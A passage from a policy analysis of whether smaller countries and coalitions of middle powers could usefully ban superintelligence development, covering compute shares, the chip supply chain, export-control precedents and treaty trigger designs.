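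The direct impact of an Israeli ban is the hardest of the five to estimate. A few dozen people with a fraction of Google's chips hardly matter if compute determines who reaches superintelligence, but they might matter a great deal if progress depends on a new idea. In that case, the location of the chips would be a poor measure of the ban's impact, though the researchers could still take the idea to Palo Alto. Israel would lose part of a valuable technology sector and perhaps some military advantage. It has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the landmine treaty, so it is not an obvious leader for a new disarmament campaign.

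The UAE, by contrast, has few frontier researchers but potentially a huge amount of compute. In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI was to be a main user of the first gigawatt, beginning with 200 megawatts in 2026.

An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The first 200 megawatts could run around 140,000 H100s, or about 2% of the compute that the five big developers were using in December 2025. The whole campus could run about 3.6 million, more than half of that total. Newer chips do more work for the same power, but the rest of the world is adding compute too, so the UAE's eventual share is uncertain. Much of the campus would also serve users instead of training models.

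If foreign developers came to depend on a site of that size, a UAE ban could remove real capacity. Developers could send a training job to another data centre within hours, but only if one had room. Shipping the chips elsewhere would take months, and building a new site with enough electricity could take years. A ban in the UAE is therefore more likely to have low leakage than one in any of the other four countries.

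However, the greater the impact of a ban by the UAE, the more the country would stand to lose. It is spending heavily to become an AI centre, and the chips come under American export licences that Washington could withhold. A ban that stopped OpenAI from using its own capacity would put at risk the relationship that made the campus possible. The UAE therefore seems increasingly to face the same dilemma as other countries. Its example would also have little effect on the United States, although its refusal to accept relocated work could matter if the United States itself banned superintelligence.

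### Which of them escape the dilemma

| Country | Capacity removed by its ban | Delay from its ban | Possible induced impact | Does it escape? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A few per cent at most, and less under ControlAI's draft | About zero | Moderate, through AISI and the G20, though most of this influence needs no ban | Not on direct impact; perhaps on induced impact | High for direct impact, low for induced |
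| France | Very small | About zero | Small alone, larger if the EU followed | Only by changing EU law | High for direct impact, low for induced |
| Canada | Very small | About zero | Some, as a host for treaty talks | Probably not | Moderate |
| Israel | Very small, unless a small team has an important new idea | About zero | Small | Probably not | Moderate |
| United Arab Emirates | Small now, perhaps substantial once the campus is full | About zero | Small | Not now; possibly later on capacity, at a rising cost | Moderate now, low for later years |

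## Countries that supply the chip industry

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan develop few frontier AI systems, but every leading developer depends on what their companies make. If any country with little frontier development of its own could stop a lot of it elsewhere, it would probably be one of these four.

A country that supplies the chip industry could ban superintelligence development within its own borders, as the British and American bills would. It could also refuse to supply developers abroad, but that is a separate trade measure and would reduce some of its most valuable exports.

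### From design to data centre

American companies usually design AI chips. Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, according to 2025 figures in Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026). Nvidia has no factories of its own to make them.

A chip factory starts with thin discs of silicon called wafers. Five companies make 90% of them, and the two largest, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are Japanese. The factory coats each wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that also comes mostly from Japan. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The light hardens or softens the photoresist, the factory washes the soft parts away, and a corrosive chemical etches the exposed silicon. The factory repeats this for each layer.

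Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Dylan describes how they work in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. A laser vaporises droplets of tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light. Air and glass would absorb it, so mirrors from the German company Zeiss guide it through a vacuum. ASML makes about 70 of these machines a year.

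Taiwan's TSMC earned a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). ANI's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts Samsung second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%. These shares include many simple chips. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors at 92%, but cites research from 2021, and TSMC has since opened a factory in Arizona.

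An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) (the shares total 101% because of rounding). Finally, TSMC joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging, where it has about 90% of the market.

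Akimitsu measures concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The HBM market scores a little under 4,000 on the second-quarter shares. But a South Korean law would bind both SK Hynix and Samsung, and counting them as one supplier raises the score to about 7,000, which is much closer to a monopoly.

Nobody has had to replace any of these suppliers, so the times below are rough guesses based on similar projects.

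| Step | Main supplier | Share | Time to replace most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | Ten years or more |
| Making advanced processors | TSMC, Taiwan | About 92% | Three to six years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | About 90% | One to three years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | About 82% | Two to four years |
| Wafers and photoresist | Several companies, Japan | More than half | One to three years |

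ASML would be the hardest to replace. It began developing EUV about 25 years ago, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*, but chipmakers did not use the machines for mass production until around 2019. A rival would know that the method works. But it would have to reproduce a network of more than 5,000 specialised suppliers, as the analyst Jeff Koch points out in The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips*.

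Even with its own expertise, TSMC took from 2020, when it announced its Arizona factory, until the end of 2024 to start mass production there. Samsung and Intel already have advanced factories, so they could take over some of TSMC's work sooner than a new factory could.

Even experienced companies struggle with new generations of HBM. Signalling problems delayed customers' approval of SK Hynix's latest version and pushed back mass production, according to Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026). Micron could expand, and China's CXMT already has 9% of the market for DRAM, the ordinary memory from which companies build HBM, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

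A chipmaker needs all of these things at once. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), having one class of chipmaking machine is not enough if another essential class is unavailable. So one country's refusal could hold up production even if the other three kept selling.

### What a domestic ban would leave alone

The direct cost and impact of a ban would be close to zero in the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. If the Netherlands copied ControlAI's British draft, Dutch researchers could not pursue automated AI research, but few of them work on frontier systems. A ban would stop more work in South Korea and Japan, since companies such as Naver and LG train their own large models, but these countries are still in much the same position as Canada or France.

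ASML could probably keep selling its machines. The draft gives suppliers of compute separate, light duties, which suggests that ControlAI meant ordinary sales to remain legal. A company that makes lithography machines may not even count as a supplier. A prosecutor might still argue that selling chips to a company that openly wants to build superintelligence recklessly facilitates its development.

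To slow foreign developers, the supplier country would have to stop sales, because a tax would have much less effect. Akimitsu shows that if an input makes up a share *θ* of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about *θ*%. For instance, if lithography machines account for a tenth of the cost of making a chip, a 20% Dutch export tax would make the chip about 2% more expensive, which AI companies would readily pay. Stopping sales would be a much bigger problem for chip factories, because they couldn't get the machines at any price.

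### What refusing supply would cost

The table compares the sales each country would give up in a year with its GDP. Both the GDP figures and the results are rounded.

| Country | Sales given up | Annual value | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | All ASML machines | €44–45 billion | Nearly 4% |
| Taiwan | TSMC's chips for high-performance computing | $127 billion | About 13% |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | $65 billion | About 3% |
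| Japan | Chipmaking equipment | Around ¥5 trillion | Less than 1% |

The Dutch figure is ASML's sales forecast for 2026, from CNA's *ASML forecasts Q4 sales above expectations on AI chip demand* (2026). Sales overstate the loss of income, because ASML buys many of its parts abroad. The company expects to keep about 56% of its revenue after production costs, or about €25 billion (2% of Dutch GDP). Dutch suppliers would lose business too, so the total loss is probably between 2% and 4% of GDP.

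Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* gives TSMC's third-quarter revenue as $46.7 billion, with 68% from high-performance computing, a category that includes some chips unrelated to AI. Subtracting production costs lowers the estimated loss from 13% of Taiwan's GDP to about 8%, but some of those costs are wages paid in Taiwan. The table also leaves out the servers that companies such as Foxconn assemble. Taiwan exported $758 billion of goods in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, mostly because of technology, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán prevé un crecimiento del PIB del 13,28 % en 2026* (2026).

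South Korea's refusal looks surprisingly cheap. The investment firm Bernstein estimates, according to Kwon, that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix sold $7.6 billion. Some of the factories could switch to ordinary memory, as SK Hynix did with part of its capacity during this year's delay.

But the refusal would become much more expensive if it worked. Without HBM, AI companies could not build new accelerators, so they would stop buying the ordinary memory and storage that go into the same data centres. Chips made up 51.8% of South Korean exports in November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*, and exports are worth about half the economy, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Chip exports therefore equalled about a quarter of the economy. They had also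 risen from about $17 billion to $63 billion a month in one year, partly because prices rose, and South Korea could lose much of that increase if prices fell back. In The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026), the economist Park Sang-hyun says a sharp slowdown in AI investment is one of the few things that could badly hurt the country's chip exports.

A Dutch refusal would be hard to limit to AI, because the same EUV machine can print both phone chips and AI chips. TSMC knows which designs it is making, so Taiwan could be more selective. Japan's equipment and chemicals are used to make nearly every kind of chip, and stopping their supply would hurt Japan's own carmakers and electronics companies far more than the figure in the table indicates.

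A ban in one country would also impose costs on other countries that supply the chip industry. Taiwan's statistics agency expects the economy to grow by 13.28% in 2026, the fastest rate in nearly half a century, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's economy expected to grow at its fastest rate in nearly* (2026). The agency forecasts growth of 6.51% for 2027, and Wagner (2026), in *Taiwan erwartet durch KI-Boom stärkstes Wachstum seit fast 50 Jahren*, reports that it counts stricter American AI regulation among the uncertainties. If the United States banned frontier development, Taiwan would bear part of the cost without having a say in the decision.

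### Retaliation and protection

The United States could seriously harm a country that cut off American AI companies. Its Foreign Direct Product Rule lets it control foreign-made goods that rely on American technology or software. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, notes that an ASML division in San Diego builds the light source in every EUV machine. Dylan adds that ASML makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.

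If the Netherlands wanted to stop the production of advanced chips, an American threat to withhold parts from ASML would be odd, because carrying it out would help the Dutch succeed, though it would also ruin the company. The United States could respond more effectively by keeping the existing machines running through ASML's American staff while putting pressure on the Netherlands in other areas, such as finance or defence.

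China could retaliate too. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal needed for some chips. Akimitsu describes how China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. A country that refused to supply anyone would risk quarrelling with both China and the United States.

For Taiwan and South Korea, the largest risk is military. The United States has about 28,500 troops in South Korea and a treaty obligation to defend it. Taiwan has no such treaty, but it buys most of its weapons from the United States and hopes for American help if China attacks. Many Taiwanese also see TSMC as a reason for other countries to protect them. If Taiwan refused to make American chips, it would remove that reason and anger the United States.

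Suppose a refusal raised the chance of a war by two percentage points, and the war would cost Taiwan ten years of national income. The expected cost would be 20% of a year's income, more than all the lost sales in the table. Japan and the Netherlands also rely on American protection, though neither faces a threat quite like Taiwan's.

### Installed chips keep running

A supply stop first slows the growth of compute. Chips already in data centres keep working, and the stock shrinks only as they fail and are not replaced.

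World AI capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and growth has not obviously slowed. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing rose 22% in the third quarter of 2026, a pace that would more than double it in a year, and each generation of chips provides more computation per dollar.

If the stock is 100 today and keeps growing at this rate, it will be 100 × 3.3ᵗ after *t* years. Factories are currently adding chips at a rate of about 119 a year (100 times the natural logarithm of 3.3). If a refusal leaves a fraction *f* of that production going, and it doesn't grow, then

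stock after *t* years = 100 + 119 × *f* × *t*

If ASML stops selling new machines, existing ones keep working, so *f* is 1. If South Korea withholds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Micron's 18% share remains. If Taiwan stops making AI chips, perhaps a tenth of production continues elsewhere.

| What stops | Compute after one year | Compute after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 330 | 1,089 |
| New ASML machines | 219 | 339 |
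| South Korean HBM | 121 | 143 |
| Taiwanese AI chips | 112 | 124 |

These are simplified cases. Micron and other rivals would expand, factories could turn phone chip capacity over to AI, and buyers would have some HBM in storage. The Dutch refusal would take effect more slowly than the table suggests, since factories would still be installing machines that ASML had already delivered. It would work faster if ASML also stopped servicing old machines.

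None of the refusals reduces compute below its starting level. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced any, the stock would take between six and seven years to halve.

Developers could also shift existing chips to research and training. The five big American developers use only around a sixth of the world's AI compute for these purposes, according to the earlier estimates. They could in principle increase their research compute more than fivefold without any new chips by renting from others and serving fewer users. This would be expensive, but a chip shortage would not stop the next few frontier models.

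Algorithms would also keep improving, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. Suppose algorithms triple the amount of useful work from each chip every year, and that superintelligence needs 100 times as much useful work as developers can do today. If no country refused to supply the chip industry, compute and algorithms together would reach that level in two years. If all chip production stopped, algorithms alone would take 4.2 years, a delay of a little over two years. If only the supply of new ASML machines stopped, the delay would be about ten months.

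These estimates of the delay could easily be wrong in either direction. A chip shortage might also slow research on new algorithms, because researchers need chips to test them. But even ten months is slightly longer than the six to nine months an American ban alone would probably achieve. A country with almost no frontier laboratories might therefore delay superintelligence as much as the United States, which has nearly all of them.

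The refusal would also affect countries unequally. American companies depend heavily on TSMC and South Korean memory, while Chinese companies can buy some chips from SMIC and memory from CXMT. China's domestic chips are worse and scarcer, but if everyone else's supply stopped, China could narrow the gap.

### How the Dutch and Japanese controls came about

The closest precedents for a refusal are the limits on exporting chipmaking equipment to China. They show that a small country can withhold a crucial machine from a great power, at least when another great power wants it to.

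Casteels writes that the Netherlands withdrew ASML's licence to send EUV machines to China in 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House. The next dispute was over older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own exports of chipmaking equipment and pressed its allies to do the same. Joe Biden raised the matter with Rutte in January 2023, and officials reached an unpublished deal later that month. The Netherlands introduced controls on the most advanced DUV machines in June.

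Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about these negotiations. One American said "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". Dylan argues that the Dutch had some influence because the United States restricted its own companies first, which officials publicly described as a down payment to win Dutch support. But the United States would probably have done this anyway to slow Chinese chipmaking. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason to hold back. They may be playing down the influence of an ally they had to persuade, but later events support their account. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over some less advanced ASML machines, and in September 2024 the Netherlands adopted matching rules.

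When a country announces in advance that it will refuse exports, its customers have time to stockpile. Dutch licences let ASML keep shipping restricted machines to China until January 2024, and its sales there rose before they fell. China's share of ASML's sales doubled from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The Dutch government revoked some of the licences early after American complaints.

Japan joined the same deal in January 2023 and began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. The rules didn't name China, their obvious target. Chinese factories then bought so much unrestricted equipment that Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking machines, earned more than 40% of its revenue in China in the year to March 2024.

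The controls slowed Chinese chipmaking. The Economist describes Chinese factories using older ASML machines to print each pattern in several stages, which is slower and more complicated. A Chinese state company was reportedly still working on a machine for chips several generations behind the best. Yet Chinese AI models have stayed within about a year of American ones for most of this time, so a shortage of chipmaking machines does not necessarily lead quickly to less capable AI.

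Japan has also restricted supplies without American encouragement. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers bought photoresist through other countries and made more of their own hydrogen fluoride, and their factories kept running. South Korea's government did not change its position during the first few years, and Japanese suppliers lost some customers for good. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

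The Dutch are now resisting further restrictions. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban the sale of advanced machines to Chinese chipmakers and the servicing of those machines, and would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt similar rules. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risks to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

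### Whether supplier countries escape the dilemma

An essay from Bond University argues that the Netherlands, not the United States, controls the most important lever in the contest over AI. This is right in a narrow sense, because no other country can make the machines. Dylan replies that leverage requires three things: an input that the great power cannot easily replace, a greater loss for the great power than for the supplier, and the ability to withstand retaliation. The Netherlands clearly has only the first. Taiwan and South Korea may also have the second, at least financially, but they are the least able to do without American protection.

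Those conditions matter most to a country that wants to bargain. A country that only wanted to slow superintelligence would not need the United States to give in. Assuming, as before, that a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 50 years of income, a refusal that cost Taiwan 13% of a year's income would be worth it if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.26 percentage points. With the hypothetical cost of a war added, it would have to lower the risk by 0.66 points, the same as for the large host facing a strategic loss. The cost of lost sales would recur every year the refusal lasted.

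Premise 1 is false if a "ban" includes refusing supply, because a country that hosts hardly any frontier development can still stop a great deal of it. But the same dilemma arises in the chip industry, because the countries with the most power over the supply of chips also earn the most from it. Both their power and their potential losses grow as AI companies spend more. Dutch resistance to the MATCH Act suggests that premise 3 holds here too. The $9 billion at stake is less than a fifth of ASML's annual sales, and the bill has the support of many politicians in the United States, which protects the Netherlands. A government that objects to a partial loss under those conditions is unlikely to give up all of ASML's sales by itself.

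Sharing information would cost supplier countries much less than withholding machines. According to Casteels, ASML says remote monitoring lets it account for every EUV machine it has installed. The Netherlands could share this data with inspectors, and South Korea could require buyers of HBM to say where it ends up. Neither country would lose many sales. These steps wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, but they would make it harder to hide new AI chips from a government looking for them.

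## Bans that wait for others, and bans passed jointly

One way to avoid the dilemma is for a government to pass a conditional ban now that takes effect only once other countries pass similar bans. Another is for several middle powers (countries with some influence over AI but little chance of leading it) to ban superintelligence together without waiting for the United States or China.

### How a trigger works

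The trigger is the rule that decides when a conditional ban takes effect. A British ban, for example, might take effect on the day the Home Secretary certifies that countries hosting half the world's frontier development have equivalent bans. Until then laboratories could carry on working, so Britain would lose almost nothing, though some investors might get nervous before the ban began.

American states have tried this with presidential elections. Since 2007, states have been passing laws that would give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with 270 of the 538 votes have joined. By 2024, the states that had joined held 209. The early states have given up very little by joining, and the laws have not yet changed how any election works.

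A ban that starts in several countries at once also has less leakage, because the work has fewer places to go. In the earlier example, A, B and C host 75%, 20% and 5% of frontier development, and the capacity each would remove by banning alone adds up to 69.5% of the world's total. If all three bans started on the same day, they would remove 100%, apart from secret projects.

But the ban stops nothing before that day. With a trigger of 50%, it can't start until A joins, because B and C host only 25% between them. Lowering the trigger to 25% would let B and C start the ban without A, but A would continue its work and superintelligence would arrive no later.

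The 50% trigger is also bad for A, because A's own signature would start the ban even if B refused to join. Only a trigger above 80% protects A, because A and C together host 80% of the compute and could not reach the trigger without B. With real compute shares of about 72% for the US and 10% for China, the trigger would have to be above 90%. At that level, any other group of countries with 10% of the world's compute could also block the ban.

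### What the trigger should count

Earlier treaties have used several kinds of trigger.

| Treaty | Trigger | Time until it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | 40 countries | 15 months |
| Nuclear ban, 2017 | 50 countries | Three and a half years |
| Montreal Protocol on CFCs, 1987 | 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption | 15 months |
| Kyoto Protocol on emissions, 1997 | 55 countries, including industrialised ones with 55% of that group's emissions | Seven years |
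| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named countries | Not in force after 30 years |

A rule that brings a ban into force once a set number of countries join is the easiest to satisfy and the least useful for superintelligence. The landmine and nuclear ban treaties both took effect without the countries that mattered most, and 50 countries without a frontier laboratory could bring a superintelligence ban into force in the same way.

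Counting shares ensures that a ban covers much of the activity, but it can give one country a veto. The United States, which produced 36.1% of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions, rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. The treaty needed countries with 55% of those emissions to take effect, and only 63.9% remained, so any country with more than 8.9% could block it. Russia had 17.4%. It negotiated a larger allowance for its forests and ratified the treaty in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia's target was easy to meet, because it was set at the country's 1990 level of emissions and the economy had shrunk a great deal since then.

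The Kyoto Protocol could take effect without its largest emitter, but an AI treaty with a share trigger above 28% would need the United States. The Montreal Protocol met a demanding share trigger quickly, but by then the largest consumers of CFCs already wanted the treaty.

Naming the countries that must ratify a treaty before it takes effect avoids accidental vetoes but gives every named country a veto. The test-ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries, which had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. More than 175 countries have ratified it, but nine of the 44 are not among them. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

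Still, the test-ban treaty has achieved something without entering into force. Its preparatory organisation built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. From 1999 to 2025 no country other than North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon, though the American and Russian pauses began before the treaty existed and may have had little to do with it.

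For superintelligence, a trigger that names only the United States and China seems best. Each would know it would not have to stop alone, and no smaller country could delay the ban to win favours. Cheap preparatory work under the law could also begin immediately, as the test-ban organisation's did. Scher and colleagues list steps that governments could take today, such as locating AI chips, developing chips that can report their location and activity, and setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials.

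### Why a leader might accept it

In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, a good trigger could make a joint pause possible. With their smaller capability gap and a winner-takes-all prize, a joint pause is worth 0.73 to the frontrunner and 0.27 to the laggard. A race is worth 0.62 − 0.15*C* and 0.23 − 0.15*C*, where *C* is the cost of losing control. Both countries therefore prefer a joint pause even if *C* is zero, but when *C* is below 2.8 they race anyway because the laggard would exploit any pause. A conditional agreement that nobody could break would prevent the laggard from doing so.

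A permanent ban is harder for the frontrunner to accept, because then nobody wins the race. Suppose a world without superintelligence is worth zero to each country, the same as watching a rival build it safely. The laggard then prefers a joint ban to a race when *C* is above about 1.5, but the frontrunner does so only when *C* is above 4.1. Most governments would presumably rather nobody had superintelligence than see a rival get it. If a world without superintelligence is worth 0.3 instead, the frontrunner prefers the ban when *C* is above about 2.1.

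All of this assumes that nobody can cheat. A treaty normally works because breaking it brings a large penalty later. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that the first country to develop superintelligence may gain so large an advantage that nobody can penalize it. A trigger settles who goes first, but it doesn't stop a country from joining and continuing development in secret.

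A conditional British ban would be a weaker signal than an unconditional one, because Britain would give up nothing at first. Companies that saw the total approaching the trigger might rush to finish their largest training runs. Somebody would also have to decide whether another country's ban is equivalent, which would be difficult even for the British and American bills.

### Other ways of waiting

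Leahy and Alfour's proposed agreements would also wait for enough countries to join, a "critical mass" for which they give no figure. Members would then put pressure on countries outside the agreement, for example through export controls on a country that builds data centres above a certain size, or sanctions or tariffs on one that automates too much of its economy.

A trigger can also depend on how dangerous AI has become. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. According to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, an announcement by two of them, countries would pause AI when AI safety institutes determine that its risks have become unacceptable. This postpones the cost of a pause until there is a clear reason to accept it, and governments that disagree about today's danger could still sign.

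Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when an AI will develop dangerous capabilities, which is a good reason not to rely on such a trigger. If the institutes notice them only after a company has trained the system, governments have to control how people use it as well as what companies train next, and that requires more intrusive inspections. If a ban needs both a warning from the institutes and the signatures of the United States and China, the lack of either can hold it up.

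Scher and colleagues propose reaching a full agreement in stages. The United States and China might begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems and notify each other of large training runs. Each stage is a small commitment and gives both countries practice at checking on each other. But the early stages, like a ban that waits for other countries, let frontier development continue.

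### What middle powers would hold

Suppose the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea ban superintelligence together. Their shares of the relevant resources are listed below, and some are rough guesses.

| Resource | Coalition's share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Research staff of the leading developers | Perhaps 10–15%, mostly in London |
| AI compute | Less than 18%, perhaps 10% |
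| EUV lithography machines | 100% |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 82% |
| GDP | Nearly 30% |
| Population | About 9% |

A coalition's joint ban on development in its member countries would remove at most about 18% of capacity and cause no delay, because the leading developers would continue in the United States. The coalition would have a large effect only by refusing to supply the chip industry.

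On the previous section's assumptions, stopping both EUV machines and South Korean memory would leave about 18% of AI chip production running. Superintelligence would then take about 3.7 years instead of two. That delay of roughly 20 months is more than twice what an American ban alone would probably achieve. In theory, South Korea could cause the same delay alone, but its American competitor, Micron, would try to expand. Micron needs Dutch and Japanese equipment to do that, and it makes much of its memory in Japan and Taiwan. A coalition could therefore block the substitutes that would undermine a ban by any one of its members.

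A coalition could also share the cost of a ban. South Korea's memory sales and ASML's total sales come to around $117 billion a year. That is 3% or 4% of GDP for South Korea and the Netherlands, but about a third of 1% for the whole coalition. If South Korea also lost all of the past year's increase in its chip exports, the cost would rise to nearly 2% of the coalition's GDP. The other members would have to compensate these two countries every year, and no existing proposal for a ban seems to include a fund of that size.

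Short of cutting off supplies, the coalition can offer access to its market or threaten to withhold it. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions that middle powers could admit AI agents to their markets only if the agents meet certain standards. American AI companies sell little in China, and the coalition has more than a third of the GDP outside China, so losing access would hurt them. But it might not stop a company that expected superintelligence to be worth far more than its European sales.

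### Plans for a coalition

ControlAI has a detailed plan for middle powers to ban superintelligence jointly, under an agreement that would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The five members in the table easily meet the GDP threshold but have less than half the population they need. Adding India alone would be enough. Without India or China, they would need about five more countries the size of Brazil. India might therefore have the kind of bargaining power that Russia had over the Kyoto Protocol.

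After the trigger, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree in advance on a list of dangerous steps in AI research and a penalty for each, rising from stricter export controls to sanctions to complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, so that no member would face retaliation alone. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to self-defence. The hope is that as the coalition grows, each superpower will see joining as a chance to isolate the other.

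The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent for the trade restrictions. It barred members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, which gave importers a strong reason to join. But the countries outside the protocol were mostly small, whereas here they would include the world's two largest economies.

The ControlAI plan leaves the details of inspection to other agreements, such as the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. Under that draft, members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. A country accused of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

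If diplomacy and sanctions failed, members could take "protective actions" against anyone developing superintelligence, including in countries that had not signed. These would include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. The attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

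MIRI's two versions of the draft differ on who decides. Scher and colleagues give control to an executive council that starts with only the United States and China. Inspections need consensus, so either country could block inspections of its own sites, though each would keep its own intelligence service watching the other. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 countries that decides by majority. This would give middle powers much more influence, which may be why a superpower would prefer Scher and colleagues' version.

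Another published plan, for multi-sovereign deterrence, would move most frontier compute into a few facilities under an international organisation. The organisation would still develop advanced AI, so this is not a ban. Its most useful idea is to let a minority of members, perhaps 30%, switch the chips off, so that a few holdouts could not prevent a pause and no single country could impose one.

The route to this organisation is much more dangerous. France, Britain and other European countries would warn that they might respond to automated AI research outside the framework, starting with market restrictions and ending, if everything else failed, with missile strikes on data centres. The author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. A European threat to bomb American data centres would be hard to believe, and if the Americans did believe it, it could lead to a war between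 nuclear powers. The plan avoids the economic dilemma but creates a different and possibly much larger risk.

### Free riders, retaliation and cheating

A coalition is likely to attract countries with little to lose, while South Korea and the Netherlands hope the others can manage without them. If South Korea stayed out and only ASML's machines stopped, the delay would be about 10 months instead of 20.

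American retaliation is the strongest reason for countries to stay out of a ban. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, notes that the United States threatened tariffs on countries that taxed digital services, because many of the companies affected were American. It argues that a coalition is much harder to block than a single country, and points out that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

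In June 2025, both a country acting alone and a group of countries gave way to American pressure over taxes. Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. That same weekend, the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from parts of a global minimum tax, after Congress had considered a retaliatory tax.

Washington can also press members one at a time. A critic of ControlAI's plan raised this objection and was told that the first version had not dealt with it. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but they would discourage countries from joining. South Korea depends on American troops, and no other member could replace them. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* adds that old alliances and distrust of Beijing lead Western countries to turn to Silicon Valley first.

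Forethought, a research organisation, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts about supply. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and advises middle powers to help the United States beat China, using America's dependence on them to bargain for access. A country can't follow both this advice and ControlAI's, because it can't trade its chips for access while refusing to sell them. Which is better depends on whether people can control superintelligence and whether the United States would keep its promises once it no longer needed its allies. ControlAI doubts both. A government that trusts Washington and thinks the technical problems are manageable would give up much less by following Forethought's advice than ControlAI's.

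**Detection** would be harder for middle powers than for a coalition led by the superpowers. They can track chip shipments, but they can't send inspectors into a laboratory in California to check whether AI systems are designing their own successors. They would have to rely on spies and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, and their draft offers asylum to people who report violations. The asylum offer would suit a coalition of democracies, since some of those researchers already live in those countries.

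Chip tracking also becomes less useful if research continues outside the ban. Scher and colleagues say the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. To give the same assurance after three years, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to less than one. An article in Persuasion warns that monitoring might become impossible within a few years. A conditional ban that waited seven years, as Kyoto did, might take effect only after inspectors could no longer enforce it.

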